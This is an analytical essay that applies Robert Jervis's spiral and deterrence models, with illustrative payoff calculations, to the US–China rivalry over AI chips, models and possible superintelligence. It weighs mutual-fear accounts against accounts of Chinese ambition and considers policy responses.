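# Spiral and Deterrence Models of the US–China AI Rivalry

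## Jervis's two models of how rivalries escalate

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two explanations of how rivalries between states become dangerous. The political scientist Robert Jervis set them out in the third chapter of his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, two states that want only to be safe frighten each other into hostility, and threats make matters worse. In the deterrence model, a state that wants to expand takes its rival's concessions for weakness and demands more. During the Cold War, Americans argued along these lines about whether firmness or conciliation would better restrain the Soviet Union. Much the same argument now surrounds US–China competition over advanced AI.

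The United States and China are competing for the most capable AI models, the chips and data centres that train and run them, and the economic and military uses of AI. Some people also see a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. They think the winner might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals. In late 2026 American companies have the strongest models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. China has plenty of electricity but much less computing power than the United States, largely because its chipmakers produce fewer advanced chips.

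### The two models step by step

In the spiral model, both sides are security seekers, meaning each would rather live with a restrained rival than gain superiority over it. Each wrongly believes that the other threatens its vital interests and relies on threats to hold the other back. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, adds that the two sides could bridge their differences, but they neglect agreement and conciliation because they are preoccupied with making threats.

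Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, breaks the process into steps in a teaching handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. One state punishes or threatens another and expects better behaviour. The target grows angry or afraid, and either widens its aims or becomes readier to fight for the aims it already had. The first state decides that its punishment was too mild and adds more. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way. The model implies a policy of conciliation and reassurance, meaning action meant to convince a rival that one is a security seeker.

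In the deterrence model, one state is expansionist and wants superiority or gains at others' expense even when it is safe. Its rival, the defender, seeks security and thinks concessions will satisfy the expansionist state. The expansionist state assumes that its threats produced the concessions, so it threatens again and asks for more. Eventually the defender changes course and issues a serious warning, but the expansionist state takes it for a bluff and moves too far, and war follows. Van Evera points out that war in this model requires two mistakes, while the spiral requires only one. The defender misjudges what concessions will do, and the expansionist state then misjudges the defender's resolve. The prescription is to refuse early and make credible threats.

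The name "deterrence model" causes confusion. It describes how conflicts arise, whereas a policy of deterrence is something a government can adopt in almost any rivalry. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, lists five assumptions that belong to the model and not to deterrence theory in general:

- The adversary is highly expansionist.
- The two sides have few interests in common.
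- The adversary understands that the defender has no designs on it.
- The adversary reads concessions as weakness.
- A retreat on one issue damages the defender's credibility on the others.

The effect of threats depends largely on whether the adversary understands that the defender is harmless. Threats cannot frighten an adversary that already feels secure into greater hostility, and firmness has no political downside, but the same threats might set off a spiral if the adversary feels insecure.

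Jervis thought that advocates of the two models disagreed mostly about the rival's intentions. Both sides could accept that threats provoke frightened states and that concessions embolden predatory ones, but they disagreed about which kind of state the Soviet Union was.

### 1914 and the 1930s

The standard example of the spiral model is the lead-up to the First World War. When Germany began building a powerful navy, Britain objected that such a fleet could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls the British position half correct. The German navy was meant for use against Britain, but British leaders often overlooked what the Germans knew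 well, that the Royal Navy could hold German colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel. By July 1914, governments also believed that whoever struck first would gain a major advantage, and German leaders thought a quick victory would soon be out of reach.

Scholars still dispute how far this was a spiral, and Jervis himself had doubts. In 1988 he suspected that the misreadings of July 1914 were not crucial, because Germany would probably have gone to war even knowing that it would face Britain, France and Russia together. British officials had argued about German aims for years before the war. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote a famous memorandum on them, and his colleague Thomas Sanderson wrote a rebuttal. Jervis did not think that historians could yet be sure whether British policy rested on the right answer. Evidence that German leaders wanted expansion, or even provoked the war, does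 not settle the dispute. As Glaser notes, a critic of the spiral model would have to show that these aims did not stem from insecurity.

The standard case for the deterrence model is Nazi Germany. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. He occupied Prague the following March and invaded Poland in September. By then Britain had promised to defend Poland, but Jervis records that Hitler spent the summer of 1939 doubting whether Britain would fight. This is close to the model's pattern, in which earlier concessions make a late warning hard to believe.

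The deterrence model does not fit the 1930s perfectly either. Jervis writes that the appeasers completely misread Hitler, but that their critics also failed to see that only war would stop him. If Britain and France had understood him, they would have fought earlier and on better terms. The 1930s are therefore good evidence that concessions to a determined expansionist state are a mistake, but weaker evidence that threats would have kept the peace.

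Other rivalries fit neither model well. Hostility between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s in what looks from outside like a spiral, up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis argued in 1988 that the exchange of threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, because Japan would risk defeat before it gave up dominating China and the United States would fight before it let Japan succeed. Historians have had a similar argument about the Seven Years' War of the eighteenth century. Patrice Higonnet held that Britain and France blundered into it by inflating a trivial quarrel, and Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery of North America was at stake from the start. A record of escalating moves, including a timeline of American and Chinese measures, is therefore not enough to show that the spiral model applies.

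Japan also complicates the models because its aims were expansionist but its reasons were largely defensive. In a later essay, *Psychology and Security*, Jervis observed that Japanese leaders wanted an empire partly because they expected a war with the West and lacked the raw materials to survive one. Glaser thinks the most important gap in both models is this kind of state, which is both greedy and insecure. Such a state becomes more fearful if it meets only firmness, and conciliation alone encourages its greed. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy 1983) also includes routes to war outside both models, such as military overconfidence and failure to prepare.

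### The security dilemma and psychological error

Jervis's account of spirals draws on two separate causes, which people often confuse. One is the security dilemma, which requires no mistake by either side. What one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. For example, a state that builds a navy to protect its shipping also gains the means to raid its neighbours' coasts. Wright (2021), in *Tribalism Among Nations*, quotes the summary in Jervis's 1976 book that states arming for defence "get too much and too little". They get too much because they can now attack, and too little because others arm in reply.

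Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, explains that even a state that knows its rival's present intentions perfectly must allow for the rival turning aggressive later. Nor can the state credibly guarantee its own future good behaviour, since leaders change and can change their minds. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Its severity depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence and whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

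Leaders with peaceful intentions also tend to make a psychological error, assuming that everyone can see those intentions. Jervis gives the example of Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state. In 1950, as American troops in Korea advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Acheson said there was no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders were still sure that they had given no cause for alarm, so they concluded that China must be implacably hostile.

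Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defence, made the same assumption about the Soviet Union. He argued that the United States should build up its arms if in doubt, because it would need them if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only have wasted money if the Soviet Union was peaceful. The argument leaves out the possibility that the arms would make a peaceful rival less peaceful.

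Jervis judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Threats are dramatic, while cooperative acts, such as the Soviet troop withdrawal from Finland after the Second World War, go almost unnoticed. The judgement is plausible, but it rests on selected historical cases, and Jervis warned that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relationships.

Van Evera thought the 1976 book had never properly spelled out what a spiral consists of. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, distinguishes them by cause:

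| Cause of the spiral | What the state gets wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | Nothing. It knows that it is threatening others and sees no other way to be safe | None given | Understanding alone will not help |
| Belief that threats make others submit | It expects compliance and meets resistance | Kaiser Wilhelm II | Learn that states under threat usually resist |
| Ignorance of the other side's interests | It does harm without realising it, then takes the reaction for unprovoked malice | The American advance to the Yalu | Study the other side's fears, and one's own past conduct towards it |

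He calls the security-dilemma kind a tragedy and the other two blunders, and prefers to keep the term "spiral model" for the blunders. Better intelligence, frank conversation and honest history can correct a blunder. But two governments in a real security dilemma may keep arming even if they understand each other perfectly. To get out, they would need to change something material, such as the weapons themselves or the safeguards against cheating.

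Jervis calls a security dilemma "deep" when both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but no available arrangement would make them safe. The simplest example is two states that each feel secure only with a larger army than the other. He says that trying to conciliate such a state, whatever its motives, would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor.

### When threats work and when concessions work

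If the models turn on what kind of state the rival is, a government needs some way of choosing between threats and concessions before historians have settled the matter. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* begins from four possibilities:

- Threats and concessions would each improve the rival's behaviour.
- Neither would, and both make it worse.
- Concessions work and threats backfire.
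- Threats work and concessions backfire.

The choice matters most where one instrument works and the other backfires, and Van Evera thinks this is often the situation.

He then offers conditions for telling the cases apart. The obvious one is whether the rival has large aims beyond those it declares. A rival that knows it has such aims will assume that others know too, and will read any concession as weakness. Threats are safest here, because the rival is only testing whether anyone has noticed. But some aggressors do not think of themselves as aggressors. Van Evera's example is Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, which he describes as forgetting each act of aggression as soon as it had committed it. A state like that experiences firmness as an unprovoked attack, so concessions may be safer even though its aims are expansive.

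The legitimacy of a demand matters in a similar way. If a state gives in to a demand with no good basis, its rival can infer that other baseless demands will succeed. Meeting a fair claim implies much less about how the state will respond to other demands. The rival's own view matters here too, because refusing a bad claim is more dangerous than it looks if the rival sincerely believes in it.

A strong rival is more likely to conclude that its threats won the concession, while a weak one is more likely to think it won because its case was just. Judged by strength alone, the United States and China each have reason to be wary of conceding to the other, since both are strong.

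Van Evera's last condition is whether the thing conceded is cumulative, meaning it adds to the rival's power to take more. A rival that gains such an asset may expand its aims simply because it has more power to pursue them. Industrial territory is the usual example, and advanced chips may be another because they can help build the next generation of AI.

These conditions are hard to apply because most of them depend on what the rival's leaders privately believe. Even a well-chosen threat can fail because it is hard to communicate. Jervis quotes a 1953 American intelligence paper on how to force an armistice in Korea. Its analysts thought that China and the Soviet Union would probably settle if they faced a clear choice between concessions and a much larger war. But they thought it would be extremely difficult to make that choice clear before military action began, and that once it had begun,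 settling would be harder because Communist prestige would be at stake.

Jervis advised governments to choose policies that would not fail disastrously if they had misjudged their rival. That means combining firmness with reassurance, so that a frightened rival has a way out and an aggressive one sees no opportunity. He admitted that neither officials nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

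### A payoff table for restraint and racing

A small amount of game theory makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose each state either restrains its AI programme or races. For a security seeker, the payoffs are these:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Race | T = 2 | P = 1 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the ranking comes from Jervis, who took it from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will chase the rabbit. Similarly, a security seeker most prefers mutual restraint and least prefers to be the only one showing restraint.

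Officials sometimes reason this way, and sometimes leave out a possible outcome. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 that compared three possibilities for railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. The memorandum favoured building but left out the fourth possibility, that neither would build.

Let p be the probability that the rival is a security seeker, and assume for now that a security-seeking rival will restrain and an expansionist one will race. Restraint is then worth 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which comes to 3p. Racing is worth 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise, which comes to 1 + p. The two are equal when p = 0.5. In general, restraint is the better choice when p(R − T) is at least (1 − p)(P − S), which gives the trust threshold:

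p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

The trust threshold is the minimum probability that the rival is a security seeker needed to make restraint the better choice. It depends on the losses from two possible mistakes. P − S is the loss from trusting an expansionist state, and R − T is the loss from racing against a state that would have restrained itself. Here the two losses are equal, so the threshold is 50%.

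The threshold p* depends heavily on the stakes. It would rise to 0.8 if restraining alone were a catastrophe (S = −3), and drop to about 0.33 if a state could fall behind and recover easily (S = 0.5). Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, which S represents, drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. He cites the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets built the bomb first. Because they differed on this, the two sides could have disagreed about the programme even if they had agreed entirely about Soviet intentions.

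Two security seekers who each put p at, say, 0.4 are enough to produce a spiral. Both race, and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it could have had.

What happens next depends on how each government interprets the other's racing. If a government makes Acheson's error of assuming that any security seeker would show restraint, it will take racing as proof of expansionist aims, and p falls to zero. A more careful government would allow that a security seeker might race out of fear. Suppose it starts with p = 0.8 and thinks that a security-seeking rival would show restraint only 70 per cent of the time. The added risk of facing a frightened rival raises the trust threshold to about 0.71, which is still below the government's starting estimate. If it then sees the rival race, its estimate should fall to about 0.55, below the threshold, and it will race too, even though it has made no error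 of reasoning.

An expansionist state would rather race alone than share restraint, so T exceeds R. Swapping the 3 and the 2 in the table turns the game into the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a single round, such a state will race even if it trusts the other side to show restraint. Jervis notes that the logic changes if the game repeats indefinitely, because each side could then lose from future retaliation. Mutual restraint with an expansionist state is then possible, though it would rest on fear of that retaliation.

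The table counts the direct loss to a state that restrains itself when its rival does not, but not the encouragement an expansionist rival might take from that restraint. It also cannot show why T exceeds R. A state that feels safe only when it is ahead ranks the outcomes the same way an expansionist state does, though its motive is fear.

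## The view that mutual fear drives the AI rivalry

Scholars in both countries argue that the United States and China are frightening each other into a race over AI. Few of them mention Jervis's spiral model by name, and most speak of a security dilemma or a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they have much the same process in mind. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Each government sees its own AI programme as defensive. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a Chinese study of American military AI, advise China to build up its own military AI so that it can defend itself if it has to. Biden administration officials told reporters that they were trying to keep China from getting ahead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).
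2. Each reads the other's programme as a bid for dominance. Ding and Jiang think the United States is putting AI into its weapons to preserve its military superiority and hegemony. In 2021 an American national commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans".
3. Each speeds up its own programme and tries to hold the other back. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. China later retaliated with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, as the technology analyst Paul Triolo recounts in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025).
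4. Each takes the other's response as proof of what it already suspected. In Beijing the chip controls look like an attempt to hold China down. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said it showed that President Trump had been right to scrap Biden's AI rules.
5. People who favour restraint lose ground at home. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

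Both governments are then back at the first step, with more reason to be afraid.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), explains the AI rivalry as a "security dilemma," a term the American political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. Xiao takes four elements from Herz: no authority stands above states, they suspect each other's intentions, they compete to protect themselves, and everyone ends up less secure. Xiao finds all four in the AI rivalry. No binding global treaty covers AI. Chinese industrial plans alarmed Washington, and Beijing sees American export controls and blacklists as containment. Governments are putting security ahead of trade, and the rivalry has not made the world any safer.

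There is plenty of evidence of mutual suspicion, but it is harder to show that AI competition has left everyone less safe. Xiao cites surveys that found a widespread sense of insecurity, but the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East gave people other reasons to feel unsafe. The lack of a world authority cannot explain why suspicion has grown, because there was none ten years ago either.

### How each side came to feel behind

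The history of China's New Generation AI Development Plan perhaps best illustrates the spiral. The State Council published the plan in July 2017, aiming to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan.

Chinese strategists had been alarmed for some time by then. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng, in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), traces their interest to late 2014, when the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy. Many of them saw it as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In early 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, which shocked the Chinese public as well as the military. Later that year the White House published two reports on AI, and Chinese strategists concluded that AI was becoming a national strategy for the United States.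 China's plan followed the next year and copied so much from the American documents that some analysts described China as carrying out America's strategy, although Americans saw the plan as China's opening move.

Zeng reviewed 140 Chinese academic articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022. Ninety of them mention the United States, and the word for it appears more often than those for all other countries combined. The writers mostly wanted to catch up with the United States and said little about overtaking it, while some American commentators said China had already won. Hu Xiaofeng of the People's Liberation Army's National Defence University wrote in 2016 that a country could recover from a late start in mechanised or computerised warfare, but perhaps not in AI, "because war may not give you time to catch up".

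These articles have limits as evidence. Their authors were mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, many of whom had a professional interest in more spending on AI. The articles were public, so they would not contain secret plans. A state that hoped to overtake the United States would have to catch up first, so talk of catching up is weak evidence of what China would do afterwards.

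China had two shocks in late 2022, the first wave of chip controls in October and the release of ChatGPT in November (Williams 2025, *Winning the Defining Contest*). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, said the Chinese had thought they might be level with the United States or even ahead, but ChatGPT "shattered that perception" (quoted in the Washington Times 2024).

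According to Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, ChatGPT raised two fears in China. One was of losing ground to the United States in technology and strategy, and the other was that generative AI might threaten the regime by undermining official ideology. The government regulated generative AI to keep order at home while pushing to improve China's own models. DeepSeek's success then made Americans anxious, which Zeng thinks intensified the race. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise reports that after ChatGPT, Beijing favoured economic stimulus and flexible regulation to help Chinese companies catch up, but has since turned back towards control as its confidence has recovered.

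Beijing's fear for its regime makes the spiral hard to end through reassurance. Washington could promise never to attack China, but it could hardly promise that American chatbots would never give Chinese users information the Communist Party wants kept quiet. Americans have a similar worry about Chinese models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) warns that widespread use of Chinese AI would embed party ideology and security flaws in foreign systems and would give Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Such fears do not depend on the rival's intentions, so they come close to a pure security dilemma, in which the rival's success is threatening in itself.

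### Who began it

People who hold the spiral view disagree most about who started the rivalry. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, recalls a period when researchers from both countries met at the same conferences and agreed on principles such as human control. Xiao attributes the change since then to American policymakers, who had regarded AI as a general-purpose technology but came to treat it as a field of national competition and finally as a matter of national security. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, describe American policy as developing from Trump's first term through Biden's presidency and putting national security at its centre by Trump's second term. Xiao's 2025 essay gives China a larger part, citing Chinese industrial policy and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme,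 as causes of American concern.

Several Western writers also put most of the blame on Washington. Triolo's account begins with "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by controlling the chips it runs on. AI safety researchers had taken up the idea because they worried about misuse by anyone, but around 2021 and 2022 the focus shifted to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, linked advanced computing to national security, and the October 2022 export controls followed. In April 2025 the Trump administration even banned exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Triolo thinks this attempt to slow China has helped create the arms race that its supporters feared.

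Triolo argues in part that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. That would not reassure an American planner much. Even Graylin, who agrees with Triolo that Washington has misread China, concedes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that the Chinese state can still direct these companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake.

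The political scientist Matthew Rendall and his co-authors Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They write that only Washington appeared to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, and that China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were in one. They also note that the United States has loosened some chip controls, which is odd for a state bent on winning a race. They rely heavily on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also worked on the study behind Transformer's article, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other.

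Zeng describes two frightened states already reacting to each other, whereas Rendall and his co-authors warn that American talk of a race might provoke China into joining one. Both could be right if they are describing different competitions. China has been trying to catch up in military and generative AI for years, but that does not mean it is racing to build superintelligence.

Other American writers are more even-handed. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, say that each government has logical economic and geopolitical objectives and that escalation by either would be dangerous.

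The Chinese and Western versions differ more deeply over American motives. Triolo and Graylin think Washington has made a mistake, partly under the influence of AI companies with a commercial interest. Chinese writers more often suspect a deliberate attempt to hold China down. If the United States wants to keep its superiority whatever China does, it is an expansionist state in Jervis's sense, and the Chinese account is the deterrence model with the United States as the aggressor, even when Chinese writers use the language of the security dilemma. The account describes a spiral only if Americans want to stay ahead because they fear what would happen otherwise.

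The two sides may also disagree about how to end the spiral. Xiao says that Westerners tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while Chinese officials tend to think trust must exist before cooperation starts. If so, an American proposal for inspections and a Chinese request for goodwill could each look like stalling to the other side. Xiao considers strategic trust unrealistic for now and suggests smaller steps, such as sharing information about AI accidents and keeping communication channels open in a crisis.

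### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and his co-authors argue that a race would be dangerous for three reasons. The first is that the United States might lose. This is true, but it will not persuade people who want to race, because they think the United States would be more likely to lose if it held back.

The second danger is war. Military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that felt vulnerable might automate decisions about nuclear weapons. AI capabilities are also much harder to measure than missile arsenals, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. If one state seemed close to a decisive advantage, the other might attack to prevent it. Triolo worries especially about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. He thinks Beijing might move against the island if it believed American companies were nearing AGI with Taiwanese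 chips.

This is speculative, and Triolo offers no Chinese source for it. Rendall and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt that either state would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to attack a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. But they might accept the risk if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

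The third danger is that humans lose control of AI. Racing would leave less time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Secrecy would make it harder to share safety research or debate the risks in public. A cautious developer might skip safety work for fear that a less cautious one would build advanced AI first.

This danger can make restraint more attractive even when trust is low. In the earlier payoff table, the trust threshold was 50%. Suppose the shared risk lowers each state's payoff by 1 point if either races. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, but racing alone falls to 1, racing together to 0 and restraining alone to −1, so the threshold drops to about 33%. If racing together is more reckless and lowers each state's payoff by 1.5 points instead of 1, the threshold drops to 20%.

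The argument can also go the other way. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could slow down and work on safety when it mattered. If he is right that an American race would be safe, and the United States would lose 2 points from a Chinese race and 1 from a joint race, the American threshold rises to about 67%. Rendall and his co-authors object that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that Washington would use its lead for safety, in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest.

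Proponents of this view would rather the two countries did safety research together, or at least shared their findings. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### What the spiral view has to assume

In its strict form, the spiral view assumes that both states are security seekers. China would be willing to stop at parity if it felt safe, and the United States would be willing to give up superiority if it could be sure that China was not seeking it. American policy makes the second assumption harder to defend. The AI Action Plan calls for global dominance, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A defender of the spiral view can attribute this language to fear, but someone who thinks China is expansionist can defend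 it as a sensible response to Chinese ambition.

The view also assumes that fear changes what each country does. American and Chinese companies would compete to build better AI even if their governments trusted each other completely. Graylin points out that Chinese AI companies compete with each other for customers far more than they work together against the United States. If most of the investment would have happened without fear, fear might explain the chip controls and the military programmes but not the overall pace of AI development. Some ties between the countries may also restrain the spiral. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?*, Cai, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks that linked supply chains, shared risks and contacts between researchers make pure confrontation unlikely.

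Several kinds of evidence would count heavily against the spiral view:

- Chinese leaders plan to use a lead in AI to coerce other countries, even where they see no threat.
- Beijing responds to American concessions by making larger demands.
- China's military AI programme grows at the same rate whether American pressure rises or falls.
- Washington goes on seeking dominance after reliable evidence that China has stopped.

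The view could become impossible to refute, because almost any aggressive act could be attributed to fear. To avoid this, its defenders need to say in advance how a frightened state would act differently once it felt safer.

### Afraid and expansionist at once

Critics object that both sides could be afraid while one of them is also expansionist. They are right, and Japan in the 1930s was an example. Fear and ambition can also go together in AI, as they do in the proposals of Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing. Di recognises that Americans fear China will beat them to a transformative breakthrough. In *China's AI Strategy*, he proposes making the rest of the world dependent on cheap Chinese AI rather than reassuring the Americans. He wants China to "encircle the cities from the countryside" in this way, a phrase from Mao's revolutionary strategy. Di does not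 speak for the government, but his proposals go well beyond keeping China safe.

Evidence of fear still counts against the pure deterrence model, which assumes that the expansionist state knows its rival has no aggressive intentions toward it. The Chinese officers and engineers in Zeng's study plainly did not believe this about the United States. If their fear was sincere and their leaders shared it, China is afraid, whether it seeks only security or wants to expand.

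Whether a greedy state is also frightened matters for policy. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) says the usual advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it by building military advantages, communicating resolve and weakening its economy. If the state is also frightened, a chip ban might make it less able to expand but convince it that it needs to expand.

Defenders of the spiral view can therefore make a weaker claim, that fear explains much of how hard the two countries compete, and that reducing it would slow them down even if some ambition remained. This could be true even if neither government had innocent motives. The strict version needs evidence of what leaders would want if they felt safe, which articles by frightened strategists cannot provide. The same problem arises with the United States, whose officials may sincerely fear a world run by Beijing. A Chinese official who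 reads "global dominance" in their plan cannot easily know whether they would settle for less.

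## The view that Chinese ambition drives the AI rivalry

Many American officials, legislators and AI executives doubt that China would settle for parity, however safe it felt. They therefore consider American restraint more dangerous than American pressure. Few of them cite Jervis, but their argument closely follows his deterrence model. They argue that Beijing wants primacy in AI for its own sake and would exploit any American restraint. In their view, a clear American lead would discourage China from mounting a challenge, while concessions on chips or access to models would add directly to its power.

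### Aims and opportunities

One argument that Chinese ambition drives the rivalry rests on timing. *2028* (Anthropic 2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, notes that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the United States imposed export controls. China set up its national chip fund in September 2014, two months before the Pentagon announced the Third Offset strategy that alarmed Chinese strategists. So China was not simply reacting to American pressure. But a country can want its own chip industry to avoid depending on others, without seeking superiority.

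Two congressional investigations in November 2026 concluded that China wants more than self-sufficiency. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications", as ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported. The stack is everything from chips to finished products. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes China's release of open-weight models as a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent. It compares the models to the cheap Huawei equipment that small American carriers bought for years and Congress later paid billions to remove.

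Some Chinese writing supports this view. Di, who has frequent contact with officials at China's planning agency, wants China to surround the West with cheap AI and urges it to grab markets "even at a loss if necessary". However, companies everywhere sell at a loss to win customers, and the congressional committees favour a tougher China policy. In testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) warned against assuming that China shares the American fixation on having the most advanced models. Scholars dispute how far China's aims extend.

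The claim that China would exploit American restraint needs less evidence about motives, because Chinese companies would have commercial reasons to keep going whatever their government wanted. Chinese developers are only months behind, so they could catch up if American companies stopped for that long. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes this complaint about even a limited slowdown.

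### Why concessions might accumulate

Van Evera's warning about cumulative assets, which help a rival take more, applies well to advanced chips. A lab with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms. It can then build better models and use them to help build the next ones.

China's chip shortage makes each American shipment more valuable. Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, estimated for the Senate that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. Selling China 160,000, or about 2% of American production, would then at least double the supply it gets from Huawei. The real effect would be smaller, because Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent computing power abroad.

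Access to American models may matter nearly as much. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic accuses them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute that American models were six to nine months ahead, and that the lead might be about 18 months without distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that estimate because it competes with the Chinese companies.

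Industrial data may accumulate as an asset, as chips and models do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how Chinese factories that use AI produce data that China can use to improve its industrial AI. Open models need less computing power to run, so this process depends less and less on the best chips. Export controls could slow the training of Chinese models without stopping this process.

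Still, the danger of cumulative concessions is probably the strongest part of the case, because Beijing's aims could grow with its power even if they are modest today.

### From a Manhattan Project to the AI supply chain

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential early version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage at least as great as the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991. He thought China could still win by building data centres quickly and stealing American algorithms and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He concluded that American labs needed much better security and that the government would eventually have to take charge of developing superintelligence.

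Aschenbrenner argued that once the United States was clearly going to win the race, it should offer China a deal to end it. Washington would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on the technology's spread. He thought Beijing would agree because it would have no better option.

In November 2024 the Commission, which Congress had created to study the security effects of trade with China, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. This was the most prominent of its 32 recommendations. The Commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted AI projects to have the highest priority for defence supplies. According to SpaceNews, the Commission also pointed in the same report to China's state investment and "techno-nationalist"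 strategies across AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and space. The investment and strategies are signs of ambition, but they do not show that China had its own Manhattan Project.

The Commission has kept the goal of leadership but changed its emphasis. Its 2025 report said that whoever led in quantum technology and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia (2026) lists some of its recommendations. Chinese open-weight models would need independent security assessments and time-limited permits for sensitive uses, and companies exporting advanced chips to China would have to certify that they were not using capacity Americans needed.

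This shift helps answer one objection to the deterrence view. Rendall et al. doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they may be right. But even without racing, Beijing could be expansionist if it is trying to make other countries depend on its chips and models.

### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for an American-led advantage in AI since 2024, although he has changed his mind about how to use it. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply chains, develop AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that joined, until even its adversaries preferred joining to competing.

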